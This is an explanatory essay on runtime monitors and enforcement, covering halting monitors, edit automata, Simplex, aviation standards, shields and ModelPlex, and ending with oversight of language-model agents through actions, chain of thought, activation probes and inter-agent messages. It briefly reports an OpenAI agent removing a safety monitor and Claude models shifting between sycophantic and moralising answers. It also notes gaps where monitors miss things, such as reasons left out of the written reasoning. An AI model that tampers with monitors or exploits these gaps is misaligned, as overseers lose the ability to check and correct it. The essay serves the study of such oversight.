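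Correcting one fault can make its opposite more common. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" answers, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. The company now measures those too. If a shop tested its refund agent only for flattery, the agent might end up lecturing customers.

In all these cases, people learned from monitoring real use what they should have tested for, and added it to their specifications. They could then check the next model for it before release, but monitoring didn't protect the people whose conversations had revealed the fault.

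### When the monitor's own requirements are unclear

A monitor built for known faults also needs updating when people discover a new fault. *Combining Runtime Monitoring and Machine Learning with Human Feedback* (Lukina, 2023) notes that monitors may fail to recognise things beyond their specification, and proposes revising them with feedback from the people who inspect failures. For neural networks, active learning can make this efficient by having people label selected cases. Somebody still has to decide what the revised monitor should detect.

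Engineers find specification difficult even for products with a clear purpose. For *Challenges in Specifying Safety-Critical Systems with AI-Components*, Malleswaran and Dinakaran (2022) interviewed ten experts about AI in driver-assistance systems and discussed the results in a workshop with people from industry and universities. They worked with Veoneer, which supplies such systems to car makers, and used automatic emergency braking as their main example.

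The practitioners reported unclear requirements, poor communication between teams, and no clear definition of the conditions in which the system was supposed to work. They also lacked metrics for runtime monitors. A monitor has to be fast and lightweight, and it often has no access to the model's internal state. More basically, the practitioners understood the word "runtime" differently and struggled to find conditions that a monitor could check while the car was moving. They also faced a trade-off between safety and reliability, because a monitor that brakes for every shadow that might be an obstacle may prevent some collisions but would brake unnecessarily so often that few people would want to drive the car.

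Ten interviews in one industry can't show how common these problems are, and practice may have improved since 2022. But while emergency braking has an agreed purpose, avoiding collisions, a team monitoring an AI agent for considerate treatment would first have to agree on what the monitor should detect.

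## Can a monitor stop harm, or only report it?

Automatic emergency braking can slow the car, but most of the monitors described so far can only raise an alarm. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (Cassar, 2018) separates three responses to bad behaviour. In runtime verification, the monitor only reports it. In runtime adaptation, the monitor may let a violation happen and then act to limit the effects. In runtime enforcement, the monitor sits between the system and the outside world and prevents the violation. If the refund agent tries to pay $620 without approval, the shop's monitor could email the owner, freeze the agent's account after the payment, or block the payment.

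A warning cannot prevent harm if nobody can act on it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a May 2016 flight in which a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. A cockpit voice warning and repeated radio calls from the instructor had no effect. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the plane less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

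### Rules that halting can enforce

The simplest way to enforce a rule is to stop a program just before it breaks the rule. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules this method can enforce. His monitor sees each step that the program is about to take, and either allows the step or ends the run. It has no information about what the program might do later. Such a monitor can enforce a rule only under three conditions:

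1. Each run satisfies or violates the rule on its own, because the monitor sees only one run.
2. No later event can repair a violation. The run may end at any moment, so the monitor can't let a violation pass in the hope of a repair.
3. Every violation shows after finitely many steps, because the monitor has to stop the run at some particular step.

Rules that meet all three conditions are safety properties. A monitor can therefore enforce the $500 rule by halting the system. It cannot enforce equal treatment this way, because that rule concerns several runs, or the promise of an eventual answer, because a later reply could still fulfil it.

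A monitor cannot enforce every safety property. The 24-hour deadline for answering customers is a safety property, but the deadline passes whether or not the agent is running. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. A monitor cannot enforce this rule by stopping the program, because time keeps passing. If the limit is set in program steps instead of seconds, stopping the program does enforce the rule, although the person waiting may then never get the resource.

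The monitor must also see every relevant step, and the program must be unable to tamper with it. To enforce a rule against sending messages after reading a file, engineers have to find every way the program can send a message, including obscure ones. An OpenAI agent has removed a safety monitor, so tampering is a practical concern for AI agents.

### Dropping, delaying and adding actions

Stopping the whole agent because of one bad payment is drastic. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) analyses monitors that can do more than stop a program. A suppression automaton can drop a single action and let the program continue. An insertion automaton can add actions, and an edit automaton can do both. If the refund agent attempts an unapproved payment, an edit automaton could drop the payment and insert a request for approval.

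Ligatti and colleagues judge these monitors by two standards. Soundness means everything the monitor lets through obeys the rule. Transparency means the monitor preserves the meaning of any run that already obeys the rule. A monitor that blocked everything could be sound but would not be transparent.

How much the extra powers help depends on how strictly one interprets transparency. If the monitor must pass each action of a good run before it receives the next one, and the program might attempt any sequence of actions, then even an edit automaton can enforce only safety properties. Any other rule has a bad beginning that a later action could repair. The monitor would have to let this beginning through in case the repair comes, but also block it in case the run ends there.

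If the monitor may delay actions, however, an edit automaton can enforce any property of finite runs. It holds back all actions until the run so far satisfies the property, then releases them together. In one example, a buyer in a market takes apples and has to pay for them. The monitor holds back the first action until the buyer pays, then lets both through. If the buyer does something other than pay, the monitor issues a warning and cancels the transaction.

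This result is less powerful in practice than it sounds. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) notes that edit automata with finitely many states can enforce only some of the regular properties, the class that finite automata can recognise. Delaying also works only for actions the monitor controls. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) describes work that distinguishes actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. The shop's monitor can hold back a payment, but not a customer's request. To meet the 24-hour deadline, it would have to insert an answer itself, perhaps a message after 23 hours saying that a member of staff will take over. Someone has to write that message beforehand and make sure that a member of staff does take over.

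### A trusted controller in reserve

A monitor can hold a payment while checking it, but it can't pause a moving car. Abate, Feron and Coogan (2019), in *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications*, point out that by the time a monitor detects a coming violation, a physical system may be unable to avoid it. Halting the car's controller would not help, because the car would keep rolling.

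Engineers developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s to handle such cases. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, describe its three parts:

- The advanced controller normally runs the system. It performs well but is too complex to verify, and may contain neural networks.
- The baseline controller is simple, and engineers have proved that it obeys the safety rule from a certain set of states, called the recoverable region.
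- The switching logic hands control to the baseline controller whenever the system is about to leave that region.

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but not a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange a list, but not add, remove or change items, and they set a timer. If the program finishes in time, a quick check shows whether the list is in order. If it runs out of time or fails the check, the slow program sorts the list. The result is always correct, even if a person does the unverified sorting.

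A steering command often can't be checked in this way, because nobody can say whether it is correct. But the switch can check whether the system would still be recoverable afterwards. Sha cites the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one. The secondary controller is based on control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the plane within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

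*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the switching rule as a formula. Let x be the current state, u_des the command from the advanced controller, u_b the command from the backup, and C_S the set of safe states. The command that the system actually receives is:

u_act(x) = u_des(x) if the predicted next state is in C_S, and u_b(x) otherwise

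A system that starts in C_S stays there because the switch either passes a command that keeps it in C_S or applies the backup, which also keeps it there. This argument doesn't depend on how the advanced controller works, so engineers can replace that controller without repeating the proof.

The argument depends on the backup, or baseline, controller. Maderbacher and colleagues complain that many designs assume this controller is correct, and say that all the safety guarantees are lost if it isn't verified. Verification methods also tend to underestimate the recoverable region, which causes unnecessary switches. Their system therefore analyses at runtime the states that triggered a switch. If it can prove that the baseline controller would have been safe from those states, it adds them to the region and does not interfere the next time they occur.

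### Calculating when to brake

Suppose a car is travelling at v = 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary lorry. Its brakes can slow it at a = 8 m/s², and they take hold t = 0.5 seconds after a sensor reading. The rule is that the car must not hit the lorry.

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish states that obey such a rule now from states in which the system can go on obeying it. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but it is not safe. The braking car is safe only if its distance from the lorry is at least:

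D = vt + v²/(2a) = 20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 8) = 10 + 25 = 35 metres

The switch must act slightly earlier than this. If it checks ten times a second, the car travels 2 metres between checks. At 36 metres the car could still stop, but after one more ordinary command it would be 34 metres away, too close to stop. The switch therefore has to start braking at the first check when the car is less than 37 metres away.

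Even 37 metres is enough only if the car doesn't speed up before the brakes take hold. If the advanced controller could accelerate at 3 m/s² during those last 0.6 seconds, the car would reach 21.8 m/s and the threshold would rise to about 42 metres. The other assumptions matter even more. This table gives D for several cases, without the allowance for the time between checks or for acceleration:

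| Speed (m/s) | Deceleration (m/s²) | Delay (s) | Distance needed (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 0.5 | 35 |
| 20 | 8 | 1.5 | 55 |
| 20 | 5 (wet road) | 0.5 | 50 |
| 20 | 2 (ice) | 0.5 | 110 |
| 40 | 8 | 0.5 | 120 |

A car that needs 50 metres to stop but has only 35 metres will hit the lorry at about 12 m/s (44 km/h), even if the sensors, the switch and the brakes all work as designed. Engineers could always assume ice, but then, even on a dry road, the car would brake 110 metres from a lorry.

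### The aviation standard ASTM F3269

The standards organisation ASTM published an aircraft standard for this architecture in 2017 and revised it in 2021. The standard is mainly for uncrewed aircraft with a "complex function", such as a machine-learning autopilot, that its makers cannot assure by the usual methods. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) describes four assured components around this function. An input manager checks incoming data, a safety monitor watches for misbehaviour, one or more recovery functions can take over, and a switch selects which function controls the aircraft.

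The standard uses two limits. Crossing the inner one, the trigger threshold, activates a recovery function. Crossing the outer one, the predefined bounds, means the system has failed. The recovery function may bring the aircraft back inside the threshold and return control, or hold the aircraft safely between the two limits. The designer has to account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, as in the braking calculation. The threshold should also keep false alarms acceptably rare and prevent rapid switching back and forth.

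A monitor without a fallback is not enough. If D_M is the set of conditions in which at least one monitor works and D_RF the set in which at least one recovery function works, the system covers only their overlap:

D_RTA = D_RF ∩ D_M

Suppose a drone's monitor works up to an altitude of 120 metres, but its only recovery function is a parachute that needs at least 30 metres to open. The coverage is then 30 to 120 metres. The standard forbids using the system outside its coverage, so the drone needs another recovery function for take-off and landing.

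In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who worked on the standard's revision, explain that the components surrounding the complex function need the same level of assurance that the function itself would have needed. The standard therefore offers an alternative to assuring the complex function before release, but the monitor and the fallback still need that assurance. ASTM also warns designers not to use the architecture to make up for a badly designed complex function.

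A fallback does not have to complete the mission. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a cargo drone from the German Aerospace Center that ends its flight if it leaves its permitted area, to avoid flying over populated land. Ending the flight is a reasonable fallback for a small drone above empty fields, but not for a passenger plane.

### Shielding a learning agent

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, so it may have to do something dangerous before it learns not to. A shield prevents this by removing unsafe actions. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, explain that engineers start with a safety property and a model of everything in the environment that matters for safety. They then treat the problem as a game in which the agent chooses an action and the environment responds in the worst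 possible way. A standard way to solve such a game is:

1. Mark every state that breaks the rule as lost.
2. Mark a state as lost if every available action could lead to a lost state.
3. Repeat step 2 until no new states are lost.
4. In each remaining state, allow only the actions that cannot lead to a lost state.

A warehouse robot works in an aisle with a charger at one end. Each minute it moves one metre away from the charger, moves one metre back, or waits, and each action uses one or two units of charge. Its battery must not run out before it reaches the charger. At 2 metres with 3 units left, the robot has not broken this rule, but its return is no longer guaranteed, because the two-minute trip back could use 4 units. At 1 metre with 5 units left, moving away could lead to that state, so the shield forbids it but allows the robot to wait or move back.

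A shield can offer the agent only the safe actions, or it can let the agent choose freely and replace any unsafe choice. When chance in the environment makes absolute safety impossible, a probabilistic shield blocks actions that leave too low a probability of staying safe.

Könighofer and colleagues report that Giacobbe and co-authors wrote 43 safety properties for 31 Atari games and built shields that looked a limited number of steps ahead. This produced the safest reinforcement learning agents then available for Atari games. However, a shield with limited look-ahead can miss a dead end further away. A video game is also an unusually easy case, because its own program is an exact model of its environment.

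In larger environments, analysing every state beforehand takes too long. Könighofer and colleagues describe a shield that analyses only the next few steps while the agent runs. This analysis is not guaranteed to finish in time, so the shield suits settings where the agent can wait without causing harm.

### What each method needs in advance

| Method | Rule | Model | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halting | A safety property | None | Stopping must be harmless |
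| Edit automaton | Any property of finite runs, if delay is acceptable | Which changes leave the meaning of a run intact | Actions to drop, delay or insert |
| Simplex | Limits on the system's state | How the system moves under the backup | A verified baseline controller |
| Shielding | A safety property | Everything in the environment that affects safety | A safe action in every state the agent can reach |

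None of these methods needs a specification of how the untrusted component works, but all of them need a written rule, and the shop has none for considerate treatment. The methods for physical systems also need a model and a fallback that engineers have checked before release.

Enforcement also doesn't ensure that a system completes its task. Abate and colleagues restrict their method to safety properties because guaranteeing that a system eventually reaches its goal would essentially require building a verified controller for the whole task. Engineers who had one would have much less need for the untrusted controller.

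### Stopping an agent halfway through a task

Developers already block some actions by AI agents as they happen. Anthropic, for example, uses a classifier to do this. Developers also have to decide what should happen after the block. This is easier than braking a car in that an action such as a refund can usually wait a few minutes, but harder in that a half-finished task may be worse than one that was finished or never started.

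Suppose a customer returns a faulty kettle. The agent sends a courier to collect it, closes the order, pays the refund and emails a confirmation. If a monitor halts the agent just after it closes the order, the customer has neither a kettle nor the money. Schneider discusses a similar case, in which a seller who has received payment must not do anything except deliver the service. Halting can enforce this rule, but the rule still allows the seller to stop without delivering. A rule that guaranteed delivery would not be a safety property.

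One solution is to treat the task as a transaction, as in the apple market. The agent prepares all four steps, and the monitor releases them together once the plan is complete. This works if the agent doesn't need the result of one step to prepare the next. But if the email must contain the courier's booking number, the monitor can't hold back the booking until the email is ready.

The braking rule suggests another test: the monitor could allow a step only if a trusted procedure could still complete or reverse the task afterwards. Before the courier collects the kettle, the monitor would check that the refund is approved and that an ordinary payment program, without a language model, could pay it. If the agent then misbehaved, the shop could stop it and let the program finish. This is roughly Simplex for a sequence of tool calls. It seems feasible for a shop with a few standard tasks, but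 it is less promising for a general-purpose agent. Braking suits most emergencies on the road, but a half-finished database migration and hotel booking need different fallbacks, and someone has to write and test each one.

Passing the case to a person covers more situations, and ASTM's standard allows a human to act as the recovery function. This works only if the person understands what the agent has already done and the situation doesn't get worse during the review. A customer can wait until morning for an email, but a website that an agent took offline for maintenance may lose sales all night.

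### Actions that nobody can undo

Some actions can't be undone. Ligatti and colleagues remark that a program can't "un-access" a resource after reading it. If the refund agent sends a card number to a stranger, the shop can cancel the card, but it can't make the stranger forget the number. The monitor has to evaluate such an action before it happens, when there may be little evidence about the consequences.

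Designers can reduce the number of irreversible actions. Deleted records can stay in a recycling bin for 30 days, and emails can wait in an outbox for ten minutes. These delays give a monitor more time to prevent harm. A check that takes three minutes can stop an email in the outbox, but the nightly review would still come too late. However, a customer who is chatting with the agent may not want to wait ten minutes for each reply.

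For the remaining actions, the shop can require approval each time, but it first has to identify them. This can be difficult if the agent has a general tool such as a command line, which offers many ways to delete a file. A monitor that recognises only the most common delete command will miss the others. Withholding permission to delete anything permanently is safer, because the restriction applies whichever command the agent uses.

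## How can proofs made before release and monitors used after it support each other?

Withholding permission to delete files protects the shop only if the agent can't get that permission some other way, for example with an administrator's password left in a shared document. Engineers may be able to prove that the permission software refuses every deletion the agent requests, but only by assuming that the agent never logs in as an administrator. A monitor can check this assumption by raising an alarm whenever an administrator login comes from the agent's server.

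Engineers call this pattern assume-guarantee reasoning. Before release, they prove that a system S meets a requirement R as long as certain assumptions hold. Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, writes such a result as

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

where ⊢ means "proves". After release, monitors check as many of the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ as they can. The monitors show whether the proof still applies to the run in progress.

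### From an assumption to an alarm

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, use the example of a water tank that must never overflow. A controller measures the level x and sets the flow f, which ranges from −1 litre per second (draining) to 1 litre per second (filling). It makes a new decision at least every ε seconds, and the tank holds m litres. Its rule is:

f ≤ (m − x)/ε

Suppose the tank holds 10 litres and the controller decides every 2 seconds. At 9 litres, it may add at most 0.5 litres per second. The proof that the tank never overflows has three steps:

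1. The level starts between 0 and m.
2. After a decision at level x, the level t seconds later is x + ft. Because t is at most ε and f is at most (m − x)/ε, the level can't exceed x + (m − x) = m. It can't fall below 0 either, because an empty tank has nothing left to drain.
3. The next decision therefore also starts from a level between 0 and m, and the same argument applies again.

This proof assumes that the starting level is safe, that the controller follows its rule and decides on time, and that only the chosen flow changes the level. Platzer's lecture slides *Verified Models & Verified Runtime Validation* explain when a monitor can check each assumption. It can check the starting level before the system is switched on, and each command before the valves move. It can check the physics only afterwards, by comparing the new level with the predicted one. Monitoring the requirement itself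 would be too late, because the first alarm would come after the tank had overflowed.

Suppose the tank holds 9 litres and the controller commands an inflow of 0.8 litres per second. This would raise the level to 10.6 litres in two seconds, so the monitor rejects the command and drains some water instead. Later, when the tank again holds 9 litres, the controller commands 0.3 litres per second, which the monitor permits. The level should be 9.6 litres after two seconds, but the sensor reads 9.7 because rain is falling into the tank. The monitor raises an alarm even though the tank has not overflowed, because the proof assumed that no water came from outside.

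An exact comparison would also raise an alarm for every tiny sensor error. Engineers therefore include expected errors in the model and prove it safe again. If the sensor may be wrong by 0.1 litres, the controller has to treat a reading of 9 as 9.1, which lowers its limit from 0.5 to 0.45. With this tolerance, however, the monitor may treat light rain as sensor error.

### How ModelPlex derives a monitor

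Writing these checks by hand invites mistakes, so Mitsch and Platzer's method, ModelPlex, derives them from the verified model. It starts from the question of whether the model could have produced the step from the previous reading to the current one. A theorem prover tries to prove that the answer is always yes. The attempt fails, because a real tank can do things that the model can't, but it eliminates every condition that always holds. The conditions left over become the monitor. For the tank, with ⁺ marking the new values, they are:

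−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε, x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺, x ≥ 0, x⁺ ≥ 0, 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε

In effect, the monitor completes the proof for the current run. This is quick because it only has to put measured numbers into a formula.

ModelPlex produces three kinds of monitor. The model monitor checks all the conditions above. The controller monitor checks only the command, before it takes effect. The prediction monitor checks what could happen by the next decision if the real system deviates from the model by up to a stated bound. If up to 0.1 litres per second might enter from outside, it rejects a flow of 0.45 litres per second when the level is 9 litres, because the level could reach 9 + (0.45 + 0.1) × 2 = 10.1 litres.

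Mitsch and Platzer's software automatically derived controller monitors for the tank and for models of cruise control, a ground robot and speed-limit control, each in less than 25 seconds. In a simulation of the tank, the controller monitor detected an unsafe command, and the model monitor detected an unexpected inflow two seconds after it began. The controller monitor alone would have missed the inflow, because the command was fine.

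### What the proof still guarantees after an alarm

If the system started in a safe state and the model monitor has accepted every step since, every measured state so far is safe. For the moments between measurements, the guarantee also needs a limit on how far reality can deviate from the model. An alarm changes the guarantee in different ways:

| Alarm | Meaning | What is still guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
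| Controller monitor | The model forbids the command | A command already proved safe replaces it, so the proof still applies |
| Prediction monitor | A deviation within the bound could make the command unsafe | The fallback takes over first, so the system stays safe if the bound holds |
| Model monitor, after the prediction monitor accepted the last command | Reality no longer fits the model | The system is still safe if the deviation stayed within the bound, but other proved properties may fail |
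| Model monitor, with no bound on the deviation | Reality no longer fits the model | Nothing; the fallback is only a best effort |

The prediction monitor can be relied on to prevent an overflow only if the rain stays within the assumed bound. Suppose engineers allow for 0.1 litres per second of rain, but a storm brings 0.3. At 9 litres, the prediction monitor accepts a flow of 0.4 litres per second, and two seconds later the 10-litre tank has received 0.4 litres more than it can hold. The model monitor raises its alarm after the overflow.

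The absence of an alarm from a monitor doesn't prove that the system is working as it should. The sensor may be wrong by more than the model allows, or the requirement may be the wrong one. For example, requiring that a tank never overflow doesn't ensure that it holds water when someone needs it. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) similarly argues that checking a system's steps does not supply a legitimate specification or establish the premises about the environment. The program that runs the monitor may also differ from the monitor's formula. Mitsch and Platzer did not rule this out, and *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* describes later work by Bohrer and colleagues that produces verified controller programs from verified models.

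The method is harder to apply to large software than to a tank. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) applies it to Autoware, an open-source driving system. Ishii proved properties of a simplified model of how the car follows its planned path, then checked recordings of simulated drives against the model's assumptions. The software reached its target points to within about 0.2–0.4 metres and 0.8 metres per second. Because the check used recordings, it measured how well the code fitted the model but could not have stopped a car.

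Monitors can also complete part of a proof that is too hard to finish before release. One way to prove a system safe is to find a certificate, a function of the system's state that guarantees safety if it meets certain conditions. When the certificate is a neural network, checking those conditions for every state can be impractical. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) proposes checking them while the system runs, and only for the states it could reach next. This monitor needs no access to the controller, but it may discover a flaw in the certificate only when the system is close to the states where the conditions fail.

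### Rushby's argument for runtime certification

Certification is a judgment that deploying a system in a given setting poses no unacceptable risk. Rushby argues that monitors can supply some of the evidence for this judgment, an idea he "somewhat provocatively" calls runtime certification. But he writes, "We do not argue that runtime methods should replace traditional, pre-deployment methods".

His argument depends on the success of those methods, which work well enough that accidents seldom happen in conditions the designers anticipated. The remaining danger comes largely from unanticipated conditions, such as major structural damage, and from assumptions that turn out to be false. Software that keeps a damaged aircraft flying has to adapt during the flight, so nobody can examine beforehand everything it will do. Monitors could detect a new situation and check that the adaptation doesn't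 break essential safety rules.

Rushby would take the properties to monitor from the assurance case for the whole aircraft. Monitoring each program against its detailed requirements would add little, because certified software nearly always meets them. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe for lack of fuel, although other tanks held plenty. A computer was issuing correct commands to the fuel pumps, but a fault kept the commands from getting through. The requirements were faulty, so checking the computer against them would have revealed nothing. A higher-level rule, such as "the pumps run at least once an hour", would have been more useful.

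Some assumptions cannot be monitored directly. In August 2005, a unit that supplied flight data on a Boeing 777 restarted near Perth, Australia. Its software assumed that at most one of its accelerometers was faulty, but two were, and the autopilot responded to essentially random data. A monitor could not simply have checked this assumption, because detecting faulty sensors is often the main difficulty. For such cases, Rushby suggests recording how software behaves during testing and flagging departures from that behaviour. Because unusual behaviour isn't necessarily wrong, it may be better to log a departure than to intervene.

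Intervention can be dangerous. In 1997, the pilots of an American Airlines A300 were trying to recover control when their displays went blank. The software was designed to treat a roll rate of more than 40 degrees per second as implausible and trigger a reset, but the plane was rolling that fast. That safeguard also relied on an assumption, so it needed the same scrutiny as the rest of the aircraft.

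Rushby applies the argument to machine learning in the slides *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*. He proposes writing the rules of safe flight or driving in logic and using separate monitors to check that the system follows them. The reliability of the combination would depend on how reliable the main system is and on the probability that the monitor has no faults. That probability could be high, because a monitor can be simple and has explicit requirements. The monitor itself still needs assurance before release, as it does under ASTM's standard.

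### NASA's centreline study

Engineers can't prove that a neural network like TaxiNet's reads camera images correctly, so researchers at NASA and their collaborators used statistics instead. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) and *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) describe their studies of a similar system, which steers an uncrewed aircraft along a runway. All the experiments used a flight simulator.

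The researchers first used SYSAI, a statistical tool that chooses which simulations to run and learns from them where the system succeeds. It concentrates on the boundary between success and failure, which saves time because each run takes about three minutes. A run succeeded if the plane stayed within a set distance of the centreline. Almost no runs succeeded with a limit of 30 feet, about half did with 40 feet, and all did with 50 feet. Runs that started left of the line did much better than those that started right of it.

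In the 2022 study, performance at the 40-foot limit was satisfactory only from about 9 a.m. to 1 p.m. The network had trained on images from 9 a.m., and earlier images were darker. In the afternoon, the plane's own shadow appeared on the runway and apparently caused the network to make errors. A black square placed over part of the image to imitate dirt on the lens did no harm in many places, but it could cause failure near the horizon or the front wheel.

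They turned these results into rules for R2U2, a monitor that checks formulas in temporal logic during operation:

| Finding before operation | Rule during operation |
|---|---|
| Success depends on the starting position and heading | Start only inside the region found to be safe |
| Performance drops in the afternoon | Operate only between 9 a.m. and 2:30 p.m. |
| A second network is worse overall but less sensitive to dirt | Switch to it when dirt appears in a risky part of the image |

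To apply the dirt rule, an ordinary program locates the blocked area and compares it with SYSAI's map of risky regions. R2U2 then ignores brief blockages. Other rules apply to the run itself. One raises an alarm if the plane points more than 10 degrees off the runway's direction for too long. If neither network meets the requirements, a switch activates a fallback, such as stopping the plane and contacting a remote operator.

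He and colleagues report how the steering system performed, but not how often the monitor caught failures or raised false alarms. Their work usefully shows that analysis before release can supply precise rules for a monitor, but it does not show that these rules keep a plane on the runway. The time limit looks questionable even on their own evidence. Performance dropped after 2 p.m. in the 2024 study, but the rule allows another half hour. Clock time is also only a proxy for the position of the sun, so the right limits probably change with the season and the direction of the runway.

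### Assumptions that nobody foresaw

He and colleagues mention snow and wet runways as conditions that SYSAI could analyse, but the statistical results don't cover them until somebody adds them. Such gaps are the main objection to assume-guarantee reasoning, because engineers neither prove nor monitor an assumption that nobody has thought of.

A survey suggests that the problem is common. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, examined 104 papers on computer-controlled physical systems and extracted 423 assumptions. When they labelled these by subject, about 54% of the labels concerned the mathematical model and only 8.5% sensing and perception. Assumptions about neural networks were also rare, even though these systems often use neural networks. Authors therefore seem to state the fewest assumptions about the components that are hardest to predict.

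ModelPlex partly answers the objection, because its model monitor can detect a deviation from the model without identifying the cause. Rain, a leak or someone adding water with a hose would each make the water level differ from the prediction. But the monitor only checks quantities that appear in the model. If the tank's wall is slowly rusting, the level will look normal until the wall gives way.

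The other reply is that engineers can learn from failures and revise the safety case. Mitsch and Platzer treat frequent alarms as a sign that the model needs revision. Rushby would use logs of anomalies to find situations that need more testing, and update the monitored rules after any incident. Suppose the tank's log shows that alarms coincide with rain. The engineers add up to 0.1 litres per second of rain to the model, which lowers the flow limit to (m − x)/ε − 0.1. At 9 litres, the limit falls from 0.5 to 0.4 litres per second. They then derive a new monitor after proving the revised design safe for rain up to that 0.1 litres per second, whereas the original proof assumed no rain.

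This reply is convincing when failures are visible and survivable. The A340, for example, landed safely in Amsterdam, and investigators could work out what had gone wrong. The reply is much weaker when the first failure is a catastrophe or when nobody notices the harm. If the system itself changes, engineers also have to do more than add a rule to the monitor. The risky regions in NASA's camera images depended strongly on how the network had been trained, so engineers who retrained it to cope with shadows would have to map the effects of dirt again.

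## What does watching a capable language model reveal?

NASA's researchers could map where their steering network failed because a few quantities, such as the plane's position and the time of day, described most of its situation. Nobody can draw such a map for a language model that accepts any text, so developers depend more on watching what the model does. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published *Loss of Oversight*, a report on how well this works and how long it will keep working. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, NGOs and universities. They conclude that oversight currently depends on model properties that are likely to erode unless developers act to preserve them.

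UK AISI's report summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, lists four "oversight surfaces", the parts of a system that an observer can examine: its actions, chain of thought, internal activations and messages to other AI systems.

### The four surfaces

Suppose the refund agent pays a customer $480 for a kettle. Its actions are the order lookup, the payment and the reply. A monitor can check them against written rules, or a language model can read the log for anything suspicious. Only the actions show what happened to the money, but the log would look the same whether the agent paid because a photo showed a crack or because the customer threatened to leave a bad review. Taylor and colleagues call action monitoring a floor for oversight, which works for tasks where a harmful action is obviously incriminating. An agent that emails the whole customer database to a stranger would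 be easy to catch, but an undeserved refund looks the same in the log as a legitimate one.

The chain of thought might reveal the reason, in a sentence such as "The policy says to decline, but this customer could hurt our rating." A second language model usually reads it, because there is far too much text for people to read. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that a model can compute only so much in a single step, so on a hard problem it writes down an intermediate result and uses it as input for the next step. Much of the reasoning on a hard task therefore has to pass through text that a monitor can read. An easy decision may need no written reasoning, and then the text can omit the real reason. Taylor and colleagues consider the chain of thought the most informative signal currently available, and among the most persuasive evidence for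 decision-makers.

Activations are the numbers that the network calculates while it processes text. The simplest tool for reading them is a linear probe:

1. Engineers collect runs with a known answer to some question, such as whether the agent knowingly broke the refund policy.
2. They record the activations h from one layer of the network in each run.
3. They fit weights w and an offset b that separate the two groups of runs as well as possible.
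4. In a new run, the probe calculates w·h + b and converts the result into a probability.

If h = (2, −1), w = (1, −0.5) and b = −1.5, the result is 2 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 1, which the standard logistic formula converts to a probability of about 73%. Real probes use thousands of numbers, but the calculation still takes little enough computation to run on every message. Developers have begun to use simple probes in some products, while more advanced ways of reading activations remain experimental.

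A probe needs labelled examples, and it can learn an accidental difference between the two groups of examples instead of the intended one. Further training may also change how the model represents a concept, so a probe that worked last month may now be less accurate. Taylor personally thinks researchers can usually find a hidden goal they deliberately built into a model if the model is aware of it. This is usually much harder when the model is unaware of the goal.

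When several agents share a task, the messages between them are worth monitoring. Suppose one agent assesses claims and another makes the payments. A manager writes "fine if the photo shows damage", and the first agent tells the second "the manager approved". The messages show that the first agent dropped the condition, which neither the manager's approval nor the payment record would show alone. Monitors can read these messages like any other text, but miss whatever the agents share by other means, such as a common database. Taylor and colleagues also warn that future systems may store memories as lists of numbers or keep updating their own weights between sessions. People could not read either as they read today's messages and notes.

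### Three ways to test a monitor

Finding an incriminating sentence in one chain of thought doesn't show how often such sentences appear when something is wrong. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, is the most extensive attempt to measure this. It defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions. This depends on both the agent and the monitor. For example, an agent that reasons honestly in French is unmonitorable for a monitor that doesn't understand French.

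This definition does not require the text to be a complete record of the model's computation. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), Guan, Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that does long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. A monitor that knows the multiplication table can still follow the text.

To score a monitor, researchers need to know the right answer. This is difficult for questions such as "Did the hint influence the model?" OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes three designs that get around this problem, used in a suite of 13 evaluations in 24 environments.

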